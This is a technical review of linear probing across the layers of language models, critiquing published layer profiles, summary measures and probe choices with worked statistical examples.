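Factual knowledge most closely matches the ResNet result because the last layer scores best, although the score dips before rising nearly ten points at the end. In the maths task, the score falls ten points between layers 26 and 31. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so sampling noise is not a good explanation.

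The method may explain the drop at layer 31. The model learned its output step for the vectors of layer 32, so applying that step to layer 31 can give poor answers even if a probe trained on layer 31 would do well. The partial recovery at layer 32 fits this explanation. Because the output step is fitted only to layer 32, these curves are not layer profiles in the usual sense.

The starting values need to be interpreted as carefully as the shapes. Chen and colleagues infer from the maths task that even the lowest layers have some capacity for mathematical reasoning. But a single layer seems unlikely to be able to check a calculation of several steps, so the 44.8 per cent more likely comes from a surface difference between correct and incorrect solutions, such as their length. The logic score rises by seven points but stays below chance, so the rise is not evidence that the correct answer becomes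 decodable at any layer.

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe for every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA 2 and Qwen families, using nine datasets with yes-or-no labels. They use "concept depth" for the claim that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and more complex ones in deeper layers.

The Cities dataset, made up of true and false statements such as "The city of Lodz is in the Dominican Republic," is a simple case. In a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, smaller than the models this report mainly covers, accuracy was 0.48 at the first layer, 0.73 at a quarter of the depth and 0.94 at half. It then stayed level, at 0.93 at two-thirds of the depth and 0.92 at 83 per cent. The test set had about 300 statements, so the standard error is roughly 0.015 and the small decline is within error.

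To locate the end of a rise, Jin and colleagues define a converging point. With $\alpha_i$ for the accuracy at layer $i$ and $d$ for the number of layers, it is

$$C = \max\left\{\frac{i}{d} \;:\; \left|\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{i-1}} - 1\right| < 0.03\right\}$$

Taken literally, this definition puts the converging point at the last layer where accuracy changed by less than 3 per cent. For a profile that is level from the middle onward, that is the final layer, which is surely not what was meant. The paper reports early converging points for easy tasks, so the intended layer is probably the one where the levelling begins. Even then, the criterion doesn't distinguish a plateau from a slow decline, because a loss of 2 per cent at every layer also meets it.

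The evidence for concept depth is mixed. The claim is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues count a dataset as easy if probes succeed on it in early or middle layers. But they also measured difficulty separately, by asking three language models the questions. The models' average accuracy was 65 per cent on CommonClaim, a set of statements that people judged to be common knowledge or not, which makes it the second hardest of the nine datasets on that measure. Yet probe accuracy on CommonClaim is level from the first layers, and Jin and colleagues class it as easy.

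The flat profile is partly an effect of the accuracy measure. In Gemma 7B, accuracy on CommonClaim is 0.74 at the first layer and 0.76 at the last, but the first-layer probe reached that score by giving nearly every statement the same label, which happened to be common. The AUROC of the same probes rises from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.75 at half depth and then levels off, as other profiles do.

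Accuracy on the harder tasks also stops rising before the deepest layers. One dataset consists of questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. In Gemma 7B, accuracy on these questions was 0.88 at two-thirds of the depth and 0.57 at the last layer. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.60 over the same stretch. The coin dataset had only about 100 questions, but a drop of 31 points is far too large to be sampling error. Jin and colleagues describe both curves as bell-shaped. So "deeper" in concept depth means roughly the middle or upper-middle layers.

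### Profiles from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters have found both plateaus and late falls. The clearest case of a profile that mostly levels off concerns text complexity. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages from 0 to 10 on aspects such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. They then trained linear probes on 250,000 passages to predict the rating from the vector of each passage's last token, and tested them on 10,000 others.

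In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.766 at layer 4 to a peak of 0.814 at layer 22, then fell to 0.801 at layer 24. With 10,000 passages, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.0035, so the drop of 0.013 is small but probably real. Yao and colleagues report the plateau and the slight fall, yet conclude that deeper layers are "progressively better" at capturing complexity. This is true of the overall trend up to layer 22, but layers 5 to 22 add rather little, because layer 4 already reaches 94 per cent of the peak correlation. The error of the probes for remaining answer length in Qwen3 4B similarly stops falling in the upper third of the model.

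The layer where the difficulty of mathematics problems is most decodable depends on the language of the test. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) took about 4,000 American competition problems, each with a difficulty score based on how often people solve it, and had a language model translate them from English into 20 other languages. They trained a linear probe to predict difficulty from the last token of the prompt in one language, then tested it on unseen problems in that language and each of the others. They scored the probe's ranking of the problems by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

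In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer for the probes was on average 30.05 of 32 within a language and 15.67 across languages, with best correlations of 0.82 and 0.78 respectively. The next table gives these peaks as relative depth and shows how much correlation the probes lose at the other setting's peak layer.

| Model | Peak, same language | Peak, other language | Loss in the same language at the other-language peak | Loss in other languages at the same-language peak |
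|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.014 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.007 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.015 | 0.114 |

Within a language, the score at the peak near layer 30 is only 0.014 higher than at about layer 16, and the standard error with 1,000 test problems is around 0.01. Civelli and colleagues also chose the strength of the probes' regularisation on the test problems, which makes the scores slightly too high. The peaks fall close to layer 30 in all 21 languages, but the problems are translations of the same set, so the 21 results are not independent. A plateau from about mid-depth, perhaps with a slight upward slope, describes the result better than a rise to layer 30.

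The late fall is large across languages. By the layer that is best within a language, the average correlation in other languages has dropped from 0.78 to about 0.61. The same-language and cross-language results come from the same model, problems and vectors, so whether difficulty "fades" in the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B depends on which texts the probe has to generalise to. Qwen3 8B has an earlier same-language peak, at 40 per cent of its depth.

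*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports a more regular fall in decodability in the late layers. Marín wrote 300 questions about financial compliance, medical protocols and transport regulation, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. The model processed every question twice, once with each answer attached, and a logistic regression probe used the answer token's vector to tell the two runs apart.

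In six models from 1 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy began at chance in the embedding, peaked at a relative depth between 0.21 and 0.52, and then fell by 0.07 to 0.12 towards the last layer. The start at chance means that the label could not be read from the answer tokens alone. The peak was 0.74 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.78 in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. A fall of 0.07 on 600 runs is about three times the standard error of the difference if one treats the runs as independent. The fall appears in all six models, but they answered the same questions, so the six results are not independent. Marín calls the shape consistent with Alain and Bengio's work, but this is accurate only for the first half of the curve, because their ResNet profile has no late fall.

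The broadest comparison uses text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts for search or classification. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reported that the best middle layer beat the last by at least 2 per cent on 32 tasks, for models including Llama 3 8B. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to more models and found advantages of up to 16 per cent. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last, and the best layer was often around halfway through the model.

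Two features of the design favour this result, which makes the embedding results weaker evidence about linear decodability than they seem. First, the last layer is a single candidate, while the best middle layer is picked from dozens and will often win by a little through luck. Chance alone is unlikely to produce an advantage of 16 per cent averaged over 32 tasks, but it could contribute to one of 2 per cent. Second, only ten of the tasks are classification tasks. The others, such as clustering texts or rating the similarity of two sentences, rely on distances between vectors. If the last layer adds a large component unrelated to meaning, that component will distort the distances, whereas a trained probe could give it no weight.

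### Why scores fall in the last layers

One explanation is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the model gives each token $v$ the score $u_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last layer's vector and $u_v$ is a vector that the model has learned for that token. Suppose that $h$ also contains an amount $c$ of some direction $d$ that encodes, for instance, the difficulty of a problem. The score becomes

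$$u_v \cdot (h + c\,d) = u_v \cdot h + c\,(u_v \cdot d)$$

If the extra term is the same for every token, it cancels when the model turns the scores into probabilities. Otherwise it shifts the prediction, and training will tend to shrink it unless the shift helps. A feature that is useful at layer 15 can therefore make the prediction worse if it is still present at layer 32.

The other explanation is that the model computes and uses the feature in the middle layers, so the feature doesn't need to stay decodable as later layers add other information. In that case, decodability can start to fall at any depth, right after the last layer that uses the feature. Neither explanation requires the model to erase the feature.

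Skean and colleagues used image models to test the role of next-token training. Four of their five models do not predict an image piece by piece in order, and in these the probes' accuracy rose through the last layer. The fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. They conclude that this kind of training causes the mid-layer peak, rather than anything particular to language.

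The comparison doesn't support that strong a conclusion, because it has only one model on one side and the five models differ in more than their training objective. One of the four, ViT, was trained on the same class labels that the probes predict, so Alain and Bengio's premises already explain its rise. BERT also counts against the conclusion. It learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, not to predict the next word, yet its middle layers also beat its last layer in Skean and colleagues' embedding tasks.

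They also propose a reason for the peak in the middle. Models that predict in order compress a text at mid-depth, they argue, which removes noise and keeps what matters. Their main measure of compression is the entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the token vectors' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. It is low when a text's vectors lie along a few directions. In Pythia 410M, a model below the 1-to-8-billion range, this entropy dips in the middle layers, and it correlates strongly with task scores across layers. But two quantities that both bend at mid-depth will correlate whatever the cause, so the correlation gives little support to the idea that compression produces the better scores.

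The multilingual results are better evidence for specialisation. A model about to write Thai must produce Thai tokens, so its last layers should become more specific to the language, and a probe trained to predict difficulty in English should then transfer poorly. Civelli and colleagues found this pattern. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, reports that in multilingual models the similarity between representations in different languages grew until about three-quarters of the depth and then declined. Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency in LLaMA 2. When they translated only the correct answers to their maths questions and left the wrong ones in English, scores for the translated answers mostly fell with depth. They took this to mean that the early layers hold the model's multilingual abilities. A simpler possibility is that the later layers, being closer to the output,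 increasingly favour English answers to English questions.

However, specialisation doesn't explain why difficulty stays so decodable within a language. A problem's difficulty score is not its next token, yet the probes for Llama 3.1 8B do as well at layer 30 as at any other layer. Perhaps difficulty remains useful to the end because it affects how the model begins its reply. That would make the result consistent with specialisation, but almost any feature affects the next token a little, so specialisation would no longer predict which features become less decodable.

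In Marín's results, probe accuracy peaks around or before half depth and then declines, so the last few layers alone can't explain the fall. The early decline fits a feature that later layers no longer use. But Marín also read token probabilities from each layer and computed the correct token's share of the two answers' combined probability. In Mistral 7B, this share ended between 0.76 and 0.79 after the correct answer and fell as low as 0.08 after the incorrect one. The two runs therefore become very different in their token probabilities while the probe's accuracy at distinguishing them falls.

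These findings are compatible if the late difference points in a different direction for each question. If the two answers to a question are "thirty" and "sixty", the late vectors may differ mainly along the direction from one of those tokens to the other, and that direction would be different for "aspirin" and "insulin". A linear probe has one direction for all 300 questions, so it can use a general signal for "wrong answer" but not a collection of differences between particular tokens. This explanation, which Marín did not test, again favours specialisation, this time as a gradual change that begins around mid-depth.

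The coin task allows a similar interpretation. Jin and colleagues ended each prompt by asking for a yes or a no, so the last layer should mostly hold the answer that the model is about to give. That answer is often wrong, as the three models they questioned directly averaged only 59 per cent accuracy. The last-layer probe in Gemma 7B had a similar accuracy of 57 per cent, but Gemma 7B was not one of the three models, so the match may be a coincidence. The middle layers may contain a usable record of the flips, which the model fails to turn into a correct answer. Researchers could test this interpretation by training a second probe on the model's own answers. If the last layers specialise in the next token, this probe's accuracy should keep rising to the last layer while the accuracy of the probe for the correct answer falls.

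## Profiles that are flat, many-peaked or irregular

Papers call curves like Profile B, the invented one that swung between 71 and 86 per cent with no trend, "distributed" or "fluctuating". Each term covers curves with quite different causes. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for four such curves in a 32-layer model.

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
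| Flat and high | 90 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| Broad plateau around the peak | 62 | 78 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 78 | 62 |
| Two real peaks | 70 | 87 | 75 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 87 | 70 |
| Random jitter | 82 | 86 | 81 | 85 | 83 | 87 | 82 | 85 |

In the flat profile, the feature can be decoded about equally well from every layer, while in the plateau this is true only of the middle half of the model. With new test texts, the two real peaks would appear at the same layers, but the jitter's ups and downs would move. With 160 test texts, an accuracy of 84 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, which is enough to produce all the variation in the last row even if the model's true profile is flat.

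Summary numbers can hide these differences. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) describes each profile partly by its centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} a_\ell}$$

where $a_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$. All four rows of the table have a centre of mass at layer 18, give or take a tenth of a layer. The measure also reacts weakly to real differences, because it counts the accuracy that guessing would reach. A feature at 50 per cent in the first four columns and 100 per cent in the last four would have its centre of mass at layer 20.7. If one subtracts the chance level first, it moves to layer 26. The peak layer is no safer as a summary. In the row with two peaks, a single test text could decide whether it is layer 8 or layer 28.

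Researchers also often call a feature "distributed" when it depends on thousands of the 4,096 entries in one layer's activation vector rather than on a few. This is separate from being spread across layers, because a feature can depend on thousands of entries at a single layer or on one entry at every layer. A layer profile shows only the spread across layers.

### A feature written once

A profile can stay flat for thirty layers although the model computed the feature in only one of them. Suppose that layer 3 of a 32-layer model detects negation. It adds $a$ times some direction $d$ (a vector of length 1) to the token's vector if the text contains a negation, and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. No later layer adds anything along $d$. Then at every layer $\ell$ from 3 to 32,

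$$d \cdot h_\ell = a\,y + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the embedding and the first three layers put along $d$ for unrelated reasons. The later layers change the rest of the vector but not this number. If $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $a = 2\sigma$, a probe that reads along $d$ labels 97.7 per cent of texts correctly at layer 3, and exactly the same texts at layer 32. At layers 0 to 2 it is at chance.

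Leung's probe for plain sentiment in Gemma 3 1B comes close to this case, except that the feature is written at layer 0, where it can already be decoded from the word embeddings. The flat profile that Li and Subramani found for word inflection may have a similar cause.

In the same thought experiment, the probe's accuracy declines slowly if each layer after the third also adds a little unrelated material along $d$, with a variance of $0.05\,\sigma^2$ per layer. Accuracy falls from 97.7 per cent at layer 3 to about 90 per cent at layer 32 because the noise around the negation signal grows, although no layer erases the signal itself.

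The curve for negation could be flat because the model computes the feature once and carries it through later layers, or because each of thirty layers computes it afresh. Researchers have to compare the layers with one another to distinguish these cases.

### Moving a probe to another layer

The most direct way to compare two layers is to train a probe at one, freeze it, and score it on the vectors of the other. Doing this for every pair of layers gives a square table of scores whose diagonal is the ordinary layer profile. In the first version of the thought experiment, the probe from layer 3 works equally well at all later layers. If layer 20 had instead cancelled the old signal and written negation along a new direction, the layer-3 probe would fall to chance at layer 20, though a new probe trained there would do well.

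AUROC is a better score than accuracy for this test because later layers may shift the vectors of all texts by the same amount along $d$. A frozen probe could then classify every text as positive and get half the labels wrong while still ranking the texts perfectly.

Researchers can also compare the probes' directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It is easiest to interpret when the direction is the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. Call this difference $\Delta_\ell$. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the difference at a later layer $m$ is

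$$\Delta_m = \Delta_\ell + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference, between the classes, in what the layers from $\ell+1$ to $m$ have added. Under pure copying, $\delta$ is zero and the cosine is 1, apart from estimation error. A low cosine therefore shows that later layers added something related to the label.

A concept's original signal can survive even when its direction changes between layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured the cosine between concept directions at the first and last layers of stretches of the network around a peak, for 17 concepts in 29 models. The mean was 0.285, compared with the 0.970 expected from estimation error alone. Henry describes this as rotation, but a cosine of 0.285 would also result if $\Delta_\ell$ stayed intact and later layers added a difference at right angles to it, making the total difference 3.5 times as long as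 the original. A probe trained on the original difference could then still work.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a related result for pairs of models. A probe trained on a base model keeps working when it is applied unchanged, at the same layer, to a successor trained to imitate another model's outputs, even though the feature's direction has rotated. This can happen when the classes are far apart. If each class average lies five standard deviations from the midpoint between them and the noise is equal in all directions, a probe whose direction has a cosine of only 0.3 with the right one still has 1.5 standard deviations between each average and the midpoint, and it labels 93 per cent of texts correctly. The cosine can't replace the transfer test, because it doesn't measure the distance between the classes.

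Transfer is also weaker evidence that layers encode a concept in the same direction if researchers first fit an adjustment between the layers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) moved probes for five safety concepts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to Mistral 7B, using a learned alignment for each pair of layers. Probes from the last Qwen layer reached an average AUROC between 0.905 and 0.925 at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of Mistral. Probes from a quarter of the way through Qwen reached 0.593 to 0.629. The scores hardly depend on the Mistral layer, so the concepts are readable over most of its depth. But they don't establish that Mistral's layers encode each concept in the same direction, because the alignment can undo a change of direction.

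Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, provide evidence on copying that doesn't require labels. They listed each text's nearest neighbours at one layer and at the next, then divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on either. In six base models, including Mistral 7B, this overlap was on average 0.121 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third. Later layers thus rearrange the texts less, so a long flat stretch there is unsurprising even if those layers compute nothing new about the feature. However, the overlap measures the arrangement as a whole, and one feature could change a good deal without changing many of the texts' nearest neighbours.

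None of these comparisons shows whether layer 20 reads the old negation signal and rewrites it along a new direction, or computes negation again from the words. To find out, researchers would have to remove the old signal and see whether the new one still appears.

### Probing several layers together

Another test concatenates the vectors from several layers and trains a single probe on the result. If every layer carries the same copy of the feature with the same errors, this joint probe should be no more accurate than the best single-layer probe. If probes on two layers are each 93 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, a joint probe can reach about 98 per cent.

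*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to predict whether a model will answer a trivia question correctly. Using an idea from Lyapunov's theory of stability, the training lowers a probe's confidence as the input is disturbed more strongly. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Falcon 7B, the scores of single-layer probes fluctuated with depth, and the best layer differed between models. A probe that read several layers beat the best single layer by 1.8 to 4.8 points in area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the probe ranks questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong.

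Luan and colleagues explain the gain by saying that early layers handle syntax, middle layers carry factual signals and final layers generate output. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. The probe reads only three selected layers, and it is a small transformer followed by a neural network, so the result applies to a much more flexible probe than logistic regression. The size of the gain is also uncertain. When they removed the multi-layer input as one of several components, the score fell by 1.9 to 5.8 points, which doesn't quite match the other range.

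Even a clean gain with a linear probe would not prove that several layers compute the feature. In the thought experiment, $\varepsilon$ limits the single-layer probe to 97.7 per cent. Suppose that all of $\varepsilon$ was already there at layer 2. A probe that reads layers 2 and 3 together can then subtract one from the other:

$$d \cdot h_3 - d \cdot h_2 = a\,y$$

The unrelated material cancels, and the joint probe labels every text correctly. The model wrote the feature only once, and the gain of 2.3 points is within the range that Luan and colleagues report.

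The gain doesn't appear for every feature either. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, probed six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for whether their replies were unsafe. Their method joins the vectors of all layers, measures the angles between the result and the joined vectors of 600 reference prompts, and trains a probe on these angles. On prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, this probe had an AUROC of 0.949, against 0.965 for a linear probe on a single layer at a relative depth of 0.8. On Toxic-chat, the scores were 0.875 and 0.886. The single layer was fixed in advance rather than optimised for each model, so the comparison if anything favours the all-layer probe.

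This result is consistent with copying but is only weak evidence for it. Joining the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B gives a vector of 131,072 entries, and reducing it to 600 angles may discard any information the extra layers added. On BeaverTails, a single-layer score of 0.965 also leaves little room for improvement.

Bakker and Louizos did see an improvement when predicting whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct, a feature closer to the one in the Lyapunov study. With 300 reference problems, the probe on the angles reached an AUROC of 0.818, against 0.779 for the single layer. Signs of correctness may therefore be spread across more layers than signs of unsafe content. However, the angles are a nonlinear transformation, so the gain may not come from the extra layers. One of the four models also had 12 billion parameters, which is above the range this report covers.

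### A plateau in two models of about 70 billion parameters

The clearest report of a broad plateau comes from much larger models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about moral dilemmas in four written steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, such as duty-based and consequence-based ethics. A linear probe at the step's last token predicted this division. The probe was scored by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual divisions, where lower is better and zero is perfect.

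In Llama, the best of 81 layers (counting the embedding) was layer 63, with a divergence of 0.1234. Layer 50 was almost as good at 0.1241, and 26 layers came within 0.005 of the best. In Qwen, the best layer was layer 17, at 0.137, and 14 layers came within 0.005. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that the probes "localize" the frameworks to the best layer in each model, but later describe the information as readable across much of the network. The second description fits the numbers better, because the difference between layers 50 and 63 is tiny and the test set had only 75 scenarios.

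However, whether scores count as nearly equal depends on the scale. A baseline whose only input was which of the four steps was being examined scored 0.159 for Llama, and the best layer improved on that by 0.036. A margin of 0.005 is about 14 per cent of that improvement. Layer 6, at 0.146, achieves only a little over a third of the best layer's improvement. The Llama profile therefore has a wide plateau but is not flat overall.

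From layer 57 onward, 23 of Qwen's layers had divergences above 1, with a maximum of 11.77 at layer 78. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training of the probes and exclude these layers from their claims. They are surely right that these scores aren't evidence about ethics in the late layers. A probe can always score close to the baseline by setting its weights to zero and giving the same answer for every text, so a divergence seventy times as large as the baseline means that the training failed, whatever the vectors contain. The failure would have been less visible in accuracy scores, which can't fall so far below chance.

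### The dip in the middle

A profile with two real peaks must have a valley between them. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, studied how far a model's vectors reflect the words of a text rather than its meaning, and found such a valley at a relative depth of about 40 to 60 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 text-embedding model are within the 1-to-8-billion range, while their Gemma 3 models and a second embedding model have 12 billion parameters.

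When each layer's vectors were used as text embeddings and tested on a standard benchmark, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose through the early layers, dropped in the middle and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few. The same models had a nearly flat profile on reranking, in which a system reorders a list of search results.

Clustering gave a jagged profile, and the scoring method is a likely cause. The benchmark groups the vectors with an algorithm that assigns each text to exactly one group, so a tiny change in the vectors can move many texts to another group and make the score jump from one layer to the next. Jumps caused this way could persist with a larger test set.

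Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover each token's identity from its vector. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around mid-depth, partly recovered, then fell again near the end. A third test used triplets of sentences, such as "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", a paraphrase of it, and the original with "closed" in place of "open". A layer passes if its vectors for the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the third. The pass rate often dipped in the middle layers when vectors were averaged over all tokens, but mostly levelled off or rose slowly there with last-token vectors.

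The dip is probably not jitter, since it spans many neighbouring layers and recurs across models and tasks. But it depends on how the researchers extracted the vectors. They say that all models show the dip in benchmark scores, yet also that the embedding models' scores stay level or rise slowly over the same layers. For the embedding models, they used the last token's vector instead of an average, so averaging may cause part of the dip in the other models.

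The result also conflicts with the finding by Skean and colleagues that the best layer for embedding tasks often lies about halfway through a model, which they attributed to compression at mid-depth. Rizwan and colleagues used the same entropy measure and found that entropy was lowest near the valley, where scores were weak. An embedding model with bidirectional attention had a similar valley, although its entropy stayed roughly constant. The two studies used different models and partly different tasks, so neither refutes the other's curves. Together they make compression a poor general explanation for good embeddings.

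Rizwan and colleagues interpret the middle layers as a transition in which the model has suppressed the wording but not yet organised the meaning. However, token identity and sentence meaning are very different features, and both become harder to read at about the same depth. A simpler possibility is that the middle layers add a lot of other material to the residual stream, which obscures both signals until later layers cancel it. The features would then remain present throughout the valley, and a probe trained before it would work again after it. If the later layers instead write the features anew, that probe would fail.

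### Concept allocation zones

The most systematic attempt to count peaks is Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, which covers 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts. Henry trained no probes. At each layer, the measure is the separation between the two classes $A$ and $B$ at the last token:

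$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_B^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(\ell)}\right)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two average vectors. In the denominator, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of all entries within one class, so the formula divides the distance by the typical spread of the texts.

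An algorithm then looks for peaks in the separation curve and cuts the network at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. Each segment is a concept allocation zone. In Pythia 1.4B, for example, sentiment has one peak, at layer 10, while temporal order has peaks at layers 4 and 12. The mean over all concepts and models was 2.20 zones.

This number is weaker evidence of real peaks than it seems. The zones cover the whole depth by construction, and a curve without any clear peak still counts as one zone, so the lowest possible mean is 1. The threshold for a peak is also very low, since a peak must rise above the higher of the two valleys beside it by only 0.5 per cent of the curve's maximum. A second rule merges neighbouring zones if the valley between them is shallower than 3 per cent of the highest peak, which makes the test stricter but still lets small dips divide a plateau. In GPT-2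 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters), the seven concepts had seven zones in total with a threshold of 10 per cent and ten with 0.5 per cent. Henry defends the low threshold with ablation, which removes a direction from the activations, but concedes that the threshold began as an arbitrary choice.

The peaks in the Qwen2.5 models are much harder to dismiss. Henry reports valleys 26 to 36 per cent deep in these models, so a threshold of 10 per cent would keep their peaks but discard the extra peaks in the Gemma 2 models.

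A peak in separation need not be a peak in decodability, because, as Henry points out, $S$ doesn't have to rise and fall with linear separability. Suppose vectors have two entries, and the class averages differ by 4 in the first entry only. At one layer, the variances within each class are 1 in the first entry and 99 in the second. At another layer, they are 99 and 1. The variances sum to 100 in both cases, so $S$ is $4/10 = 0.4$ at both layers. With bell-shaped noise, however, the best linear probe labels 98 per cent of texts correctly at the first layer and 58 per cent at the second. Variance in entries irrelevant to the concept can also create peaks in $S$, because a layer that adds such variance lowers $S$ without making the concept harder for a probe to read.

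Another reason for caution is that the paper's results changed between versions. Version 1 (May 2026) reported a mean of 3.4 zones. In version 2 (August), Henry attributes the change in the mean to the earlier dataset, which had fewer text pairs than intended. With the full dataset, the highest peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45 of 48, and a second peak for causation disappeared. Henry also withdraws version 1's claim of support for a consistent order of concepts across model families. Version 2 confirms none of the seven predictions Henry published before the main analysis.

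In one of the failed predictions, Henry expected the shallower of two peaks to reflect individual words and the deeper one to reflect their combination. If so, the direction at the shallower peak should resemble the embeddings of words associated with the concept. But the cosines were about 0.02 at both peaks, no higher than for random directions. These data don't support the idea, though it may still be right, because the test was small and a layer can encode a word without using the direction of its embedding.

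The two peaks differ in direction. In 34 cases with several peaks, the mean cosine between the shallow and deep directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A mean of 2.20 zones across some 245 combinations of concept and model suggests there were many more such cases, so the comparison probably used a stricter selection. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the low cosines imply that later layers contributed a new difference between the classes, which rules out pure copying. Version 1 also described an abrupt "phase transition" between two encodings at the valley. Henry has withdrawn this claim because a later check found no reliable match between the valleys and the layers where the direction changes most. The direction may turn gradually across the whole stretch, in which case the valley in $S$ is not a boundary between two encodings of the concept.

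## Whether a profile survives a change of classifier or preprocessing

Henry's zones come from a separation formula, and a probe on the same vectors might have peaked at other layers. Two probes can also disagree with each other. *What are They Thinking?* contains an example. It describes linear probes that detect from the last token's vector in Llama 3 8B whether a short text expresses ambition. Some of these probes received all 4,096 entries of the vector, and others received a summary of 20, 40 or 80 numbers. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

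| Numbers the probe receives | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 74 | 73 |
| 40 | 75 | 78 | 84 |
| 80 | 82 | 80 | 88 |
| 4,096 | 81 | 91 | 92 |

When a probe for ambition receives the whole vector, its accuracy rises in the first half of the model and then levels off. When it receives only 80 numbers, accuracy is roughly level in the first half and rises in the second. These numbers are the vector's positions along its principal components, the directions in which the vectors of a set of sample sentences vary most. The standard deviation of each result is below one point, so chance variation in training doesn't explain the difference. Much of what a probe can use to detect ambition at layer 15 apparently lies in directions with less variance, which the 80 numbers omit. Both profiles are correct, but the 80-number profile mostly measures how far ambition coincides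 with the main directions of variation.

### Four ways to fit the same kind of boundary

Most published probes classify a text by the sign of a score, $s = w \cdot h + b$. They differ in how $w$ is chosen. In the table, $y$ is the label, either $+1$ or $-1$.

| Probe | How it chooses $w$ |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Minimises the average of $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$ plus a penalty |
| Ridge regression | Minimises the sum of $(y - s)^2$ plus a penalty |
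| Linear support vector machine | Minimises the average of $\max(0, 1 - ys)$ plus a penalty |
| Difference of class means | Sets $w = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$, with the boundary halfway between the two averages |

The penalty is $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ in each case, up to a constant factor. The support vector machine assigns no loss to texts that are on the correct side by a clear margin, so borderline texts determine its boundary. Ridge regression counts a score of 3 as an error when the label is 1, so texts that are easy to classify can still move its boundary.

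These four probes can all represent the same decision boundaries, so any difference between their profiles comes from how they were fitted and is not evidence that some layers encode the feature non-linearly.

The difference of class means is the simplest of the four and the easiest to mislead, because it ignores how much each entry varies within a class. Suppose this variation follows a bell curve with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the class averages. With the boundary halfway between them, a linear probe's accuracy is

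$$\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \Delta}{2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Take vectors with two entries. The class averages differ by 2 in both, but the standard deviation within a class is 1 in the first entry and 10 in the second. The best choice of $w$ nearly ignores the second entry and classifies 84 per cent of texts correctly. The difference of class means weights both entries equally and gets 58 per cent. If researchers first rescale each entry to unit variance, the difference of class means also reaches 84 per cent.

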